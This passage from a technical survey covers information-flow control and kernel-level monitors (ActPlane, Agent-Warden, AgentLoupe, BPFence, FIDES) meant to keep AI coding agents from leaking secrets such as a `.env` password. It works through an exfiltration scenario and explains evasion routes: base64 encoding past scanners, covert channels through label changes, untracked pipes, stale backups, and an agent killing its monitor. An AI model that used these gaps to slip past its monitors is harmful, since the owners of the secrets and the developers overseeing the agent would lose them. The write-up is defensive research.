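| `cat` sends the text through a pipe to the harness | {env} | {env} | {env} | – | – |
| `cat` exits, and the harness writes the report | {env} | {env} | – | {env} | – |
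| The developer restarts the agent | {env} | {} | – | {env} | – |
| The harness forks, and the child execs `send.py` | {env} | {} | – | {env} | {} |
| `send.py` reads the report | {env} | {} | – | {env} | {env} |
| `send.py` tries to send data to an outside host with label {}, and the monitor refuses | {env} | {} | – | {env} | {env} |

The monitor refuses the last operation because {env} ⊈ {}. The process that opened `.env` ended long before, but the label on the report connects it to `send.py`.

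Without the restart, the fork would have given `send.py` the label {env} before the script read anything. Every other command from that harness would have got the label too, including a harmless package download. A restart helps only if the new harness starts afresh. If it reloads the old conversation from disk, it reads a labelled file and gets the tag back.

The test process also reads `.env`, so its label becomes {env}, like that of `send.py`. The developer's policy gives the database the label {env}, and {env} ⊆ {env}, so the monitor allows the test process to connect to it. The two processes differ only in where they send the data. A process with an empty label can still contact any host, whereas a fixed list of approved hosts would restrict it too.

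Flume instead gives every outside destination a permanently empty label, so the tests would need a trusted program with authority to release the password to the database.

### The same run with the password encoded

Suppose the password is `hunter2`, and the agent passes it through the `base64` program before writing the report. The program encodes it as `aHVudGVyMg==`, so a scanner that searches outgoing data for `hunter2` finds nothing.

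The labels are the same as before. The harness has the label {env} when it starts `base64`, so the new process inherits {env}. The harness, which already has the tag, receives the encoded text and writes it to a report, which also gets the tag. `send.py` reads the report, and the monitor refuses the connection for the same reason.

The propagation rules do not depend on the content of the data. Denning built this into her model by assuming that the class of a result depends on the classes of the inputs and not on the function that combines them. Compressing the password, reversing it or translating it into another alphabet therefore does not change its label.

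Because labels spread regardless of what the text says, they also end up on text that is safe to publish. If the agent reads `.env` and then writes "The tests fail because the port number is wrong", that report gets the label {env}.

### What a missing label means

If labels only grow and the monitor applies the rules to every operation it observes, the following invariant holds:

If t ∉ S(x), then no chain of observed operations has carried data from the source of t to x.

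This follows by induction along the chain, because the source has the tag t, each operation passes it on, and nothing removes it, so t would have reached x. Krohn and colleagues make this argument for a user, Bob, who has downloaded a text editor he does not trust. Bob needs four guarantees. An untrusted process that reads his secret files has his tag, and a process with the tag can write only to processes and files that also have it. The untrusted process cannot remove the tag, and it cannot use the network or any other channel that the system does not control. If all four hold, the editor cannot leak Bob's files through operations that the system controls, and Bob does not have to inspect its code.

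Under the invariant, a missing tag means there was no observed path from the secret to the data, but a tag does not show that the data contains anything secret. For example, the report about the port number has the same label as a report that contains the password.

Tracking also covers only paths that the monitor observed. If two processes share memory and the monitor does not watch that channel, the password can cross without its tag. Copies made before the labelling began also lack the tag, which matters a good deal for passwords because people keep them in more than one place. If an old, unlabelled backup of `.env` holds the same password, a process can read the backup and send the password out with an empty label, because tags are based on the file that data came from rather than on its value.

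### Noninterference

A stronger guarantee, noninterference, would cover all influence, even when no data is copied. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, quote the usual informal definition, which is that one group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does with certain commands "has no effect on what the second group of users can see."

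To apply it to a tag t, call a process high if its label contains t and low if it does not. Take any two histories of the system, h₁ and h₂, that contain the same low events in the same order and may differ in everything that high processes did. Noninterference requires that

low(h₁) = low(h₂) ⇒ view(h₁) = view(h₂)

Here low(h) is the history with all high events deleted. The view is what low processes can observe from then on, including which operations succeed and which the system refuses.

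The invariant concerns the paths data took in a single run. Noninterference compares runs, so it also forbids a high process from sending a signal through something other than data. In Krohn and Tromer's example, an operating system numbers new processes in sequence. If a high process starts five processes, a low process can learn the number five from the gap between the process numbers of two children it started, one before and one after. The invariant still holds because no file, pipe or message passed between them, but the low process has seen an effect of the high one, which noninterference forbids.

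Strict noninterference is too restrictive for the running example. Whether the tests pass depends partly on the password, so telling an unlabelled process that they passed would violate noninterference. Krohn and Tromer use a modified definition that lets a high process influence a low one through a program authorised to remove the tag.

With that modification, they prove noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume. The proof holds with high probability because it relies on identifiers that nobody can guess. They acknowledge that it does not show that the actual software follows the model, and that the model leaves out the processor, memory, disk and network, which a program could still use to signal.

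### When a label change carries information

The propagation rules above change labels automatically. When `cat` reads `.env`, the label on `cat` rises even if the program wasn't written to handle labels. Asbestos, a research operating system from 2005, updates labels this way when processes send each other messages. Each process has a send label, which records what has influenced it, and a receive label, which limits what it will accept. When process p sends a message to q, the kernel checks that p's send label is within q's receive label. If so, it raises q's send label to the combination of the two send labels.

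A change in a file's class can itself carry information, as Denning warned in 1976. If the class rises above a user's clearance, the file disappears from that user's view, and two people could agree beforehand that the disappearance means "0".

Krohn and Tromer show how the same idea applies to Asbestos. In their example, a labelled process leaks one secret bit to an unlabelled accomplice through an unlabelled helper. To signal a 0, the labelled process sends the helper a message, which raises the helper's label and so stops it from contacting the accomplice. To signal a 1, it sends no message. If the helper has received nothing by an agreed time, it reports this to the accomplice, which it may do because its label is still empty. The accomplice gets the bit from whether the report arrives.

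In both cases, no chain of messages led from the secret to the accomplice, so the invariant held but noninterference failed. According to Krohn and Tromer, this channel can leak kilobits per second on Asbestos because the system creates processes very quickly. At that rate, a password would leak in a fraction of a second. The Asbestos team acknowledged the general problem that the kernel's own records for tracking information provide a covert channel. They aimed to make any such channel require several processes, so that a later version could limit it by slowing down process creation.

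HiStar (2006) and Flume (2007) instead require a process to raise its own label before it can receive labelled data, so the helper has to choose in advance whether to do so. If it raises its label, it can receive the message but can no longer write to the accomplice. If it doesn't, the message never arrives, and Flume drops it without notifying the sender or receiver. In both cases, what the helper can send to the accomplice no longer depends on the secret.

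In Flume, a process that wants to change its label from L to L′ needs permission to add every tag in L′ − L and remove every tag in L − L′. For a secret like Bob's files, any process can usually add the tag and read the secret, but only a trusted program can remove the tag afterwards. The owner can also restrict who may add the tag, which prevents everyone else from reading the secret. HiStar has a similar limit, called clearance, on how far a process may raise its label.

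Automatic labels are good enough for a careless coding agent, because it does not signal through label changes. That channel matters when an agent, or whoever wrote the text it follows, is trying to get the password out and the agent can start any number of processes.

### What the three systems required of existing programs

Asbestos required the most change because it is a new operating system, in which programs communicate by messages. Unusually, a send can report success even though the kernel never delivers the message. Asbestos imitates pipes and open files using these messages. To demonstrate the system, Efstathopoulos and colleagues adapted a Unix web server to use a new kind of process that keeps each user's data separate. Without this separation, a server that handled many users would soon accumulate all their tags and be unable to reply to anyone.

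HiStar is also a new operating system, but a library on top of it imitates Unix. In *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues report porting the compiler gcc, the shell ksh, the remote-login program OpenSSH and other standard software, in many cases with few or no changes to the source.

An unmodified program has no code to raise its own label, so another program has to set the label when starting it. Zeldovich and colleagues demonstrate this with the virus scanner ClamAV, which has to read a user's private files and, at over 40,000 lines, is too large to check easily. A 110-line program called `wrap` starts the scanner with a tag already in its label. The scanner and any helper it launches can read the files but cannot contact the network or the program that downloads virus updates. Only `wrap` may remove the tag, and it passes the result to the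 user. If `wrap` is correct, the scanner can leak the files only through covert channels, such as variations in processor use, which HiStar does not close.

Flume runs on ordinary Linux, so a developer can keep the operating system and most of the software. Programs under its control cannot make most system calls directly, so a modified system library routes those calls through a monitor. Other programs work as before. Krohn and colleagues ported MoinMoin, a 91,000-line wiki, by changing about a thousand lines and adding a security module of about the same size. The new version closed at least three security holes in the original, but it was 43 percent slower at reading pages and 34 percent slower at writing them. Unlike the two purpose-built systems, Flume also depends on the whole Linux kernel having no bugs that would give an attacker full privileges.

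In the running example, explicit labels would make the run fail earlier. If the harness started `cat` with an empty label, `cat` could not open `.env`. The harness would have to start `cat` with the label {env} and raise its own label to {env} before it could read the output. The report would then get the label {env} when the harness created it, and `send.py` could not read the report if it started with an empty label.

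The harness must therefore decide, before each command, whether that command will need protected data. This is easy for a virus scanner or a fixed test suite, whose needs are known in advance, but much harder for a coding agent, whose scripts can open any file. Starting every command with {env} would avoid failed reads, but it would also prevent the agent's package downloads from reaching the network.

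## Tracking by the operating system kernel

Recent monitors for AI agents raise labels automatically, as Asbestos did, so the harness does not have to decide in advance which commands need protected data. They run on ordinary Linux and require no changes to the monitored programs. They use eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which adds small programs to a running kernel.

The harness records only the command that starts `send.py`, while the kernel handles every file the script opens and every connection it makes. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared its kernel monitor with Langfuse, which records an agent's model calls and tool calls. In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and a separate program later read the renamed file. Langfuse's record ended with the agent's own application, while the kernel monitor connected the later read to the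 agent. Langfuse can link separate programs if developers adapt each one to pass a shared identifier, but that is not realistic for scripts an agent writes as it works.

### How eBPF adds checks to the kernel

A developer compiles an eBPF program to bytecode, a compact form that does not depend on the type of processor. The kernel's verifier analyses the program and rejects it if it might loop forever or access memory out of bounds. If the program passes, the kernel translates the bytecode into native instructions and attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel's code. The program runs whenever execution reaches that point. It can keep data between runs in maps, which are tables in kernel memory that several eBPF programs can share.

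The kind of hook determines what the program can do. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, calls an event "controllable" if a program can refuse it and "observable" if a program can only record it. Hooks of the Linux Security Module (LSM) framework make an event controllable, because the kernel runs the program before a sensitive operation completes and cancels the operation if the program returns an error. Tracepoints only allow observation, because they run the program after an event has happened. Kprobes can attach to any kernel routine, but they also only allow observation.

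The verifier prevents a faulty program from crashing the kernel, but it also limits what the program can compute. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *AgentLoupe*, a monitor that searches network traffic for prompts. Each program had only 512 bytes of stack memory, and an ordinary process reassembled long messages. Copying a label from a file to a process is much simpler, so it fits easily within these limits.

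Loading eBPF programs requires special privileges, and the agent must not have them. Dimobi, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) list the eBPF functions that malicious programs commonly use, including one that can kill any process. A monitor needs this kind of power to stop a process that breaks a rule, but an agent could use it to kill the monitor.

### A rule for `.env` in ActPlane

ActPlane, built by Zheng and colleagues, tracks labels and refuses operations. Each rule connects a source to a target. The source is a program, file or network endpoint, and whatever matches it gets a label. The target is an operation, such as starting a program, writing a file or making a connection. Each rule also has an effect (what ActPlane does when the rule matches) and can include an exception and a reason to show the agent.

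In ActPlane's grammar, a rule for the running example could look like this, if the test database is at the address 10.0.0.5:

```
source ENV = file "**/.env"

rule env-to-database-only:
  block connect endpoint "*" if ENV
    unless target "10.0.0.5"
  because "Data from .env may go only to the test database."
```

The first line gives the label `ENV` to any file named `.env`, and the label then spreads through reads and writes. When a process tries to connect, ActPlane checks whether the process has the label and whether the address is the permitted one. It therefore allows the tests to reach the database, and it stops `send.py` if the label reached the report. As before, the developer would also have to permit the address of the model's provider.

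ActPlane stores each set of labels as a 64-bit number in which every bit stands for one label. To combine two sets, it applies the bitwise OR operation, which sets a bit in the result if either input has it. Suppose bit 0 stands for `ENV` and bit 1 for `AGENT`, a label that marks the agent's own processes:

| Event | Calculation | Label of the process |
|---|---|---|
| The harness starts | – | 10 |
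| The harness forks, and the child execs `cat` | copy | 10 |
| `cat` reads `.env`, which has the label 01 | 10 OR 01 | 11 |
| `cat` tries to connect to another host | bit 0 is set, so the rule applies | 11 |

This is the union of two sets, which the processor computes in one instruction. The same design limits ActPlane to 64 distinct labels at a time, so a machine with more than 64 secrets would need some of them to share a label. ActPlane also supports up to 128 rules, and no project in the study by Zheng and colleagues had more than 66 policies.

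As with any such labels, a missing `ENV` label shows only that no data from `.env` arrived through operations that the hooks observe.

### Rules the agent cannot remove

To keep the agent from loosening the developer's rules, ActPlane assigns every process tree to a policy domain, which determines the rules that apply there. A child domain has all the rules of its parent and can add its own:

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

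Suppose the developer loads the `.env` rule and starts an agent, which then starts a second agent to change the layout of a page. The first agent can give the second a domain without network access by submitting a compiled change to a checker in the kernel. The checker accepts new labels, new rules and a narrower scope, but rejects any change that would remove an inherited rule or alter its effect.

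If an inherited rule forbids saving a change unless a certain event has happened, the agent could try to define a label that makes the event appear to have happened. The checker therefore also rejects new labels that would satisfy an inherited rule's exception.

A rule counts as higher authority if someone loaded it before the agent started, whether a person or another program wrote it. Zheng and colleagues don't count ActPlane's compiler among the components that must be trusted, because they argue its bugs could weaken only the agent's own rules. This is hard to accept, because the same compiler translates the developer's rules. If it mistranslated the `.env` rule, the kernel would reliably enforce the wrong rule. Galletta counts the compiler as a trusted component, which seems right.

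### Refusing an operation or killing the process

A rule in ActPlane has one of three effects. `notify` lets the operation go ahead and informs the agent. `block` uses an LSM hook to refuse the operation before it happens. `kill` terminates the process after the operation. Zheng and colleagues suggest `block` for an agent that has made a mistake and can try something else, and `kill` for a compromised agent.

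`kill` may come too late to protect a secret, because `send.py` may have already sent the password. A rule that matches the connection attempt is more likely to prevent the leak, because an ordinary connection carries none of the program's data until the program sends some. But the process still has to die before it does so. Killing `send.py` also leaves the harness running, so the agent can start another script if the password is still in the model context.

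ActPlane can block actions only on machines where BPF is on the kernel's list of active security modules, according to its loader documentation. On other machines, rules can only notify or kill, according to the project's README by Zheng and colleagues. The same `.env` policy could therefore prevent a leak on one computer but only respond to it on another.

Before the agent starts, the compiler in Galletta's system, BPFence, checks whether the kernel can refuse the event that would violate each policy. If the kernel can only observe the event, the compiler accepts a policy that raises an alert but rejects one that calls for denying the operation or killing the process. The developer then gets an error message instead of a security rule that silently does less than it appears to.

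### The test on coding rules

Zheng and colleagues first had a coding agent translate 607 rules from software projects into ActPlane's language. All of them compiled, only two needed a second attempt, and the translation cost about three cents per rule. This shows that a current model can write the language easily, but a rule that compiles can still be too narrow or too broad.

They then compared ActPlane with other monitors on 38 of these rules from 15 projects. A typical one forbids the agent to commit a change unless the tests have passed since it last edited the code. For each rule, a language model wrote five traces, which are sequences of an agent's actions. Two obeyed the rule, and the other three broke it directly, through a script, or through a command that looked harmless but triggered the forbidden action from another file. This gave 76 compliant traces and 114 violations.

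The researchers replayed each trace, let an agent continue for up to five more steps, and had a language model judge the outcome. The judge counted a violation as correctly handled if the monitor intervened and the agent became aware of the violation and could work towards compliance. It counted a compliant trace as correctly handled if the monitor did not interfere.

| Monitor | Correct outcomes | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant traces disturbed (of 76) |
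|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that reviews each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks labels across tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane's advantage came mainly from indirect violations. When the forbidden action was hidden in another file, the three monitors that check tool calls detected almost nothing. ActPlane still detected the action when a subprocess performed it, which is good evidence for enforcement in the kernel. With a second model, ActPlane scored 77.4 percent and the ranking stayed the same.

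Explanations matter less for protecting secrets. ActPlane detected 77.2 percent of violations with explanations and 75.4 percent without them, but agents complied after 97.7 percent of detections when they received the reason and after only 31.4 percent when they received a generic refusal. Compliance is the purpose of monitoring a rule about running tests, but with a password, it matters far more whether the data left the machine than whether the agent later found an acceptable way to finish its task.

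The scoring is also too generous for secrets because the judge's instructions count a visible warning as a correct outcome even if the monitor did not stop the operation. A warning can be enough when an agent commits a change without running the tests, since it can run them afterwards, but a warning that arrives after a password has been sent is too late to protect it. Across the 607 translated rules, 66 percent of the clauses only notify, 29 percent block and 5 percent kill.

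Zheng and colleagues attribute most mistakes to the translation of rules, not to the kernel engine. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 false alarms. When they gave the translating agent the evidence from each missed violation and let it revise the rule once, detection rose to 94.7 percent. But they tested the revised rules on the same traces that had prompted the revisions, so the result shows that developers can correct a rule after it fails. That helps their workflow but does not undo a leak that has already happened.

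The language model judge is probably a smaller concern. Qwen3.6-27B was both the agent and the judge in the main test, but the researchers reviewed 50 random judgments and every case the judge had flagged, and they agreed with all of them.

The larger problem is that the test contained little about secrets. In the 607 rules, 60 percent of hooks concerned starting programs and 37 percent concerned writing files. Less than 1 percent concerned network operations, so the sample of 38 rules can only have included very few that stop data from reaching the network. Of the 607 rules, 95 define a file as a source, but that file need not be secret. One of ActPlane's published examples labels schema files to remind an agent to regenerate code from them.

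### The test on safety tasks

A second test is closer to the problem of leaks. Zheng and colleagues ran the 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks in OpenAgentSafety with and without ActPlane. Completing these tasks requires doing something unsafe, such as sending out credentials, erasing system settings or altering financial records. Before each protected run, a coding agent wrote rules based on the task description. It produced rules for the kernel to enforce in 303 tasks and none for the other 58.

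The agents behaved unsafely in 106 tasks without ActPlane and in 28 of those tasks with it, a reduction of 74 percent. ActPlane also intervened in 16 percent of the 255 tasks that had been safe without it (roughly 40), because a rule matched a harmless operation close to the forbidden one.

These results are encouraging, but the rules were easier to write because the task descriptions often named the files, commands or kinds of destination involved in the unsafe action. In the running example, the developer asks only why the tests fail, without mentioning `.env` or the outside host, so a generator that read only the request would probably not write the rule that stops `send.py`. A developer could avoid this problem by writing a general rule for `.env` in advance. The 74 percent figure combines all kinds of harm, so it is not an estimate of how many credential leaks ActPlane prevents.

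The researchers sorted the 28 failures into three kinds:

- The harm was in a chat message and left no trace for the operating system to observe.
- The agent wrote unsafe content into a file that it was allowed to write.
- The harm happened inside another service, for example through an upload or a change to a database.

An agent can leak a secret by printing it in a chat that an attacker can read, as NVIDIA's testers persuaded agents to do. Zheng and colleagues consider this outside ActPlane's scope. Failures inside other services are more worrying, because the generator had written a rule for the intended destination, but the agent reached the same result by a route that the hooks did not cover. Zheng and colleagues propose stopping such cases with hooks that understand the protocols those services use.

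### The cost of checking every operation

ActPlane checks its rules on every relevant system call, which adds some overhead. Zheng and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.9 percent when they replayed 68 tool actions with 32 rules loaded. Compiling the Linux kernel, which starts many processes and opens many files, took 6.5 percent longer, also with 32 rules. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4 percent.

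Individual operations can slow down much more. Opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane and 13.4 microseconds with 100 rules. The added delay hardly matters to an agent that waits 2 to 10 seconds for each response from its language model. No rule matched during these measurements, so they exclude the time needed to explain a refusal and find another approach.

On 21 coding tasks chosen because they contained enforceable rules, ActPlane also raised the implementation and testing score by 9.7 points over an unprotected agent, but raised the compliance score by only 2.8 points. Nothing in this small sample suggests that the monitor made the agents worse at their work.

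### Systems that record where data came from

A provenance system records which processes and files influenced one another, usually so that an investigator can reconstruct events later. PASS did this in 2006 and CamFlow in 2017. CamQuery, from 2018, also propagates labels and can refuse an operation that matches a query. Zheng and colleagues call CamQuery the earlier system closest to ActPlane.

According to ActPlane, the main differences are that CamQuery targets intrusions, has a general query language and does not explain its refusals to an agent. ActPlane's explanations are a substantial advance for workflow rules. For preventing leaks, the ability to refuse an operation because of a label matters more, and CamQuery already had it.

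All these systems attach labels to whole processes and files. Other trackers follow individual bytes or processor instructions, which is more precise but adds more overhead. A byte-level tracker could label a password in a process's memory as secret without also labeling harmless text elsewhere in that memory. ActPlane gives up that precision so that it can cover a whole session with little overhead.

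Agent-Warden brings provenance tracking to agents in a very simple form. It keeps one marker for each process or file, which starts at the agent and means that the process or file is connected with the agent's activity. Cui and colleagues define four rules for spreading it:

1. A child process inherits the marker from its parent, and a process keeps the marker when it execs another program.
2. A marked process passes the marker to a regular file when it writes to the file.
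3. A marked file passes the marker to a process that reads it.
4. A marked child passes the marker to its parent when it exits.

Agent-Warden applies the read and write rules only if the operation succeeded and moved at least one byte. It attaches a file's marker to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, so renaming the file does not remove the marker. In the test with the renamed file, the marker spread as expected in all 30 runs of each configuration, and the overhead ranged from 0.2 to 3.5 percent. The scenario was fixed in advance and had a known answer, so these runs show that the rules work as designed but not how often they would miss a real data flow.

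A report that contains the password gets the same marker as any other file the agent wrote, because both come from the agent. An operator could presumably start the marker at `.env` instead, but Agent-Warden only records events and cannot refuse a connection. The marker also disappears when the computer restarts or the kernel removes the inode from memory to free space, so a report on disk could lose its marker while still containing the password.

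### A new label for every prompt

AgentLoupe instead identifies which request to the language model led to an action. It attaches probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, so it can read the agent's exchanges with the model in plain text. When it recognises an independent new prompt, it creates an identifier and attaches it to the thread that sent the prompt. The identifier then spreads to child processes, written files, programs and network sockets.

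Bao and colleagues show why this is useful with an agent that installs a malicious script to run every hour. The system's scheduler starts the script after the agent has finished, so the script is not a descendant of the agent's process. The script file still has the identifier, which lets an investigator connect the later network activity to the prompt that caused it. In another case, AgentLoupe linked a harmful command to an instruction that an earlier session had planted in a project's instruction file.

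AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new identifier because otherwise a long session would gradually connect everything to everything else. It records the link between the old and new identifiers and prevents an older identifier from replacing a newer one.

This works for attribution but not for secrecy. Suppose the agent reads a password from `.env` and writes it into the report in response to the first prompt, then starts `send.py` in response to the second. The report has the first identifier, and `send.py` has the second. When `send.py` opens the report, AgentLoupe rejects the older identifier and logs the rejected transfer. An investigator can follow that record afterwards, but a check when `send.py` connects would find only the second identifier, even though the script now holds the password.

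Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses real ones. Their evidence is the two case studies and a performance test, in which overhead was at most 8 percent. Incomplete records can still help an investigator, but anyone relying on a system to block leaks would need to know how often it misses links.

### Remembering events without labelling data

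BPFence tracks past events without attaching labels to files. Galletta's main example is an attacker who reads a private key for the remote-login protocol SSH, connects to another machine on the SSH port, and then starts a program. Each step can be legitimate, so the policy forbids starting a program only if the first two steps have already happened in that order. BPFence compiles the policy into a monitor with a few states and runs it in the kernel. Galletta proves that the monitor follows the policy's formal definition.

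A similar policy could forbid a process from connecting to the network after it reads `.env`. But in Galletta's example every process has its own monitor, so the policy would let `send.py` connect, and would block the tests unless it made an exception for the database.

Galletta's threat model assumes that the attacker does not deliberately evade known policies, for example by splitting the steps across processes with fork. Coding agents routinely split their work this way without intending to evade a policy. The proof therefore gives strong assurance about the events in a single monitor's history, but it does not show that the history includes every process that handled the secret. Galletta also explicitly excludes noninterference, because BPFence evaluates one run at a time.

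### A secret that returns through a pipe

In the running example, the password reaches the harness through a pipe from `cat`. If the harness does not get a label at this point, neither does the report, and `send.py` can send the report anywhere.

Some older systems did not need to track pipes. According to Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide*, Trusted Solaris performed no access checks on reads from or writes to unnamed pipes, because the processes at both ends had the same label, inherited from a common ancestor, unless one had used a special privilege to change it. This reasoning fails when labels rise automatically, because `cat` acquires a label that the harness did not have when it started `cat`.

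The four recent systems differ in what happens to the harness:

| System | What its label or state records | Effect on the harness when `cat` returns the password |
|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | Sources named in the rules | Unspecified for pipes |
| AgentLoupe | The prompt that led to an action | It keeps the identifier of its prompt, which does not refer to `.env` |
| BPFence, with one monitor per process | Earlier events in that process | None |
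| Agent-Warden, if the marker started at `.env` | A connection with the marked source | It gets the marker when the child exits |

The paper and README by Zheng and colleagues don't specify how ActPlane handles pipes. The paper lists read and write among ActPlane's hooks. Linux programs use the same system calls for pipes as for files, so those hooks could in principle pass the label through a pipe. The README instead lists hooks for fork, exec, exit, open, unlink, rename and connect. Processes can use an unnamed pipe without opening it by path, so a tracker that relied on the open hook would miss it.

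The problem does not arise in Zheng and colleagues' `.env` example because the same process reads the file and tries to connect. A developer who wants to protect secrets with ActPlane should therefore test the pipe case first. The developer can have a child process print a labelled file, have the parent write the output to a new file, and check whether a third process that reads the new file can connect to a forbidden address.

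AgentLoupe's list of transfers includes files and network sockets but not pipes. This omission does little harm to AgentLoupe's own purpose here, because the harness sent the prompt and already has its identifier, so AgentLoupe can still attribute the report to that prompt.

Agent-Warden does not track pipes either, and Cui and colleagues leave them to future work. Agent-Warden's exit rule partly makes up for this. When `cat` exits, its parent gets the marker, whether or not the parent read any output. If that parent is a shell, it passes the marker to the harness when it exits. In the test with the renamed file, this rule connected a monitoring script to the marked file that its child process had read.

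The exit rule is deliberately conservative in assuming that a child process may have returned to its parent whatever influenced it. This is reasonable when the tracker cannot observe the channel between them. But the tests in the running example also read `.env`, so if the marker started there, the harness would get it after every test run, even if the tests reported only that three of them had failed.

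The rule can also act too late. A parent can read from a pipe while the child is still running, so if a child printed the password and kept running, the harness could read it and then write the report or contact an outside host while still unmarked. And if the parent exits before the child, Linux gives the child a new parent, often a system process. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Warden may then pass the marker to this new parent, although the output went to another process.

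## When the secret passes through the language model

Suppose the kernel monitor handles the pipe correctly, so the harness has the label {env} after the agent prints `.env`. The harness then adds the password to the model's context, and the model answers with an explanation, a command or the text of a file. A kernel monitor can observe the bytes sent to and from the model, but it cannot determine which parts of the answer derive from the password.

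A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates each token from all the tokens in its context, including those it has already written. Tracking data through this calculation would therefore link every word of the answer to every word of the context, if only slightly. Searching the answer for a password doesn't work either, because the model can encode the password or base a decision on it without repeating it.

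*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit propagation. Propagation is explicit if pieces of the original text appear in the new text, possibly transformed, and implicit if the original only influenced the agent's decision to produce the new text. For instance, an agent that reads the password `hunter2` and then opens a public issue titled "Choose stronger credentials" has revealed something about the password without copying any of it. Labels in this design include a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is useful for alerts that a person will review. But if a rule blocks only data above a certain score, an attacker can rephrase his instructions until the score falls below it.

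Other researchers try to estimate which messages in the context influenced the model's answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies these messages and has the model generate the answer again from those alone. The second answer cannot copy a password that was missing from its input, but the choice of messages still depended on the whole context. According to Kolluri and colleagues, RTBAS instead estimates influence from the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token counts, and from a language model's judgement. Christodorescu and colleagues object to probabilistic security checks in general, because even if a monitor is right 99 percent of the time, an attacker can search for inputs in the remaining 1 percent.

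### One read labels the rest of the session

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the propagation of labels through language models an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that the output depends on everything in the context. If the context consists of messages m₁ to mₙ, then

S(output) = S(m₁) ∪ S(m₂) ∪ … ∪ S(mₙ)

In the simplest agent that Costa and colleagues describe, the harness keeps one label for the whole conversation and adds each new message's tags to it. Any tool call the model proposes gets this label, for both the choice of tool and the arguments.

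The following session shows the effect. The policy allows data tagged `env` to go only to the model's provider, the database and the developer's screen.

| Step | Event | Label of the message or request | Contains the password | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer asks why the tests fail | {} | No | – |
| 2 | The agent searches the web for the error message | {} | No | Allowed |
| 3 | The agent reads the test file | {} | No | Allowed |
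| 4 | The agent prints `.env` | {}, but the output has {env} | Only the output | Allowed |
| 5 | The agent tells the developer that the port number is wrong | {env} | No | Allowed |
| 6 | The agent writes `/tmp/report.txt` | {env} | Yes | Allowed, and the file gets {env} |
| 7 | The agent corrects a spelling mistake in the README | {env} | No | Allowed, and the file gets {env} |
| 8 | The agent repeats the web search from step 2 | {env} | No | Refused |
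| 9 | The agent requests a package from a public site | {env} | No | Refused |
| 10 | The agent posts "Fixed" as a public comment | {env} | No | Refused |

Every request after step 4 has the tag, although only the report contains the password. The two web searches use the same words, but the model wrote the second one after reading `.env`, and nothing in the conversation proves that the password didn't influence it. The README on disk now has the tag as well, so a new session that reads it will pick up the tag too.

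Shortening the conversation does not clear its label. If the model summarises the earlier steps, the summary also derives from labelled text. Deleting the output of step 4 leaves the messages the model wrote after reading it. To get back to an empty label, the harness would have to restore the conversation to its state after step 3, and the agent would lose its diagnosis.

### Labels that list readers

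Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies labels that list permitted readers to an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco has written to ask about the sales, but he is not yet allowed to know them. Each email's label lists the people who may read it. The agent reads both emails before it drafts a reply, so the reply gets the label

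{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in this set, so the agent may not send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the email's label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The intersection would then be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send him the reply.

Tags combine by union and reader sets by intersection, but both express the same restriction. Let R(t) be the people who may read data with the tag t. Someone may read data with several tags only if every one of those tags permits it, so the readers of data with the label S are

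R(S) = the intersection of R(t) for all t in S

Adding tags therefore adds conditions, and fewer people can meet them all. For two labels S and T, this gives

R(S ∪ T) = R(S) ∩ R(T)

The test for sending data also reverses. With tags, the destination must accept every tag on the data, whereas with reader sets, the data's label must include every recipient.

Readers can also be machines. In the running example, `.env` could have the label {database, provider}, and a public web page's label would list everyone. Text based on both gets {database, provider}. Reader sets make the check at the sink simple, but they do not record which source imposed a restriction. If Priya later agrees to share the sales figures, a system with tags can remove her email's tag, but the label {Alex} alone does not show whose email excluded Marco.

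### How FIDES hides values from the planning model

Costa and colleagues avoid labelling the whole conversation by keeping restricted data out of it. Their system, FIDES, stores such data in variables and gives the planning model, which chooses the tool calls, only the variables' names. This develops an idea by Simon Willison called the Dual LLM pattern, in which a second model without tools handles untrusted text. If FIDES hid data according to its secrecy label, the running example could go as follows:

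1. The planning model requests the contents of `.env`, and the tool returns them with the label {env}.
2. The conversation has the label {}, which does not include `env`. FIDES therefore stores the contents in its own memory under a name such as `#read_file_0` and adds only that name to the conversation.
3. The planning model requests a database connection and gives `#read_file_0` as an argument. FIDES checks the call against the tool's policy, using the label {env} for that argument and {} for the decision to call the tool. If the policy allows the call, the tool gets the real value.
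4. The planning model requests a web search. Its context still has an empty label, so FIDES allows the search.

FIDES can label the parts of a tool's result separately. If a tool returned each setting in `.env` as its own field, the port number could stay visible while only the password went into a variable. The agent could then see that the port is wrong and still use the network. However, someone would have to write that tool and decide which settings are secret.

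Sometimes the planning model needs information from a variable. It can open the variable, but the conversation then gets the variable's label. Or it can send a question to a quarantined model, which reads the variable but cannot call any tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the combined label of the question and the data.

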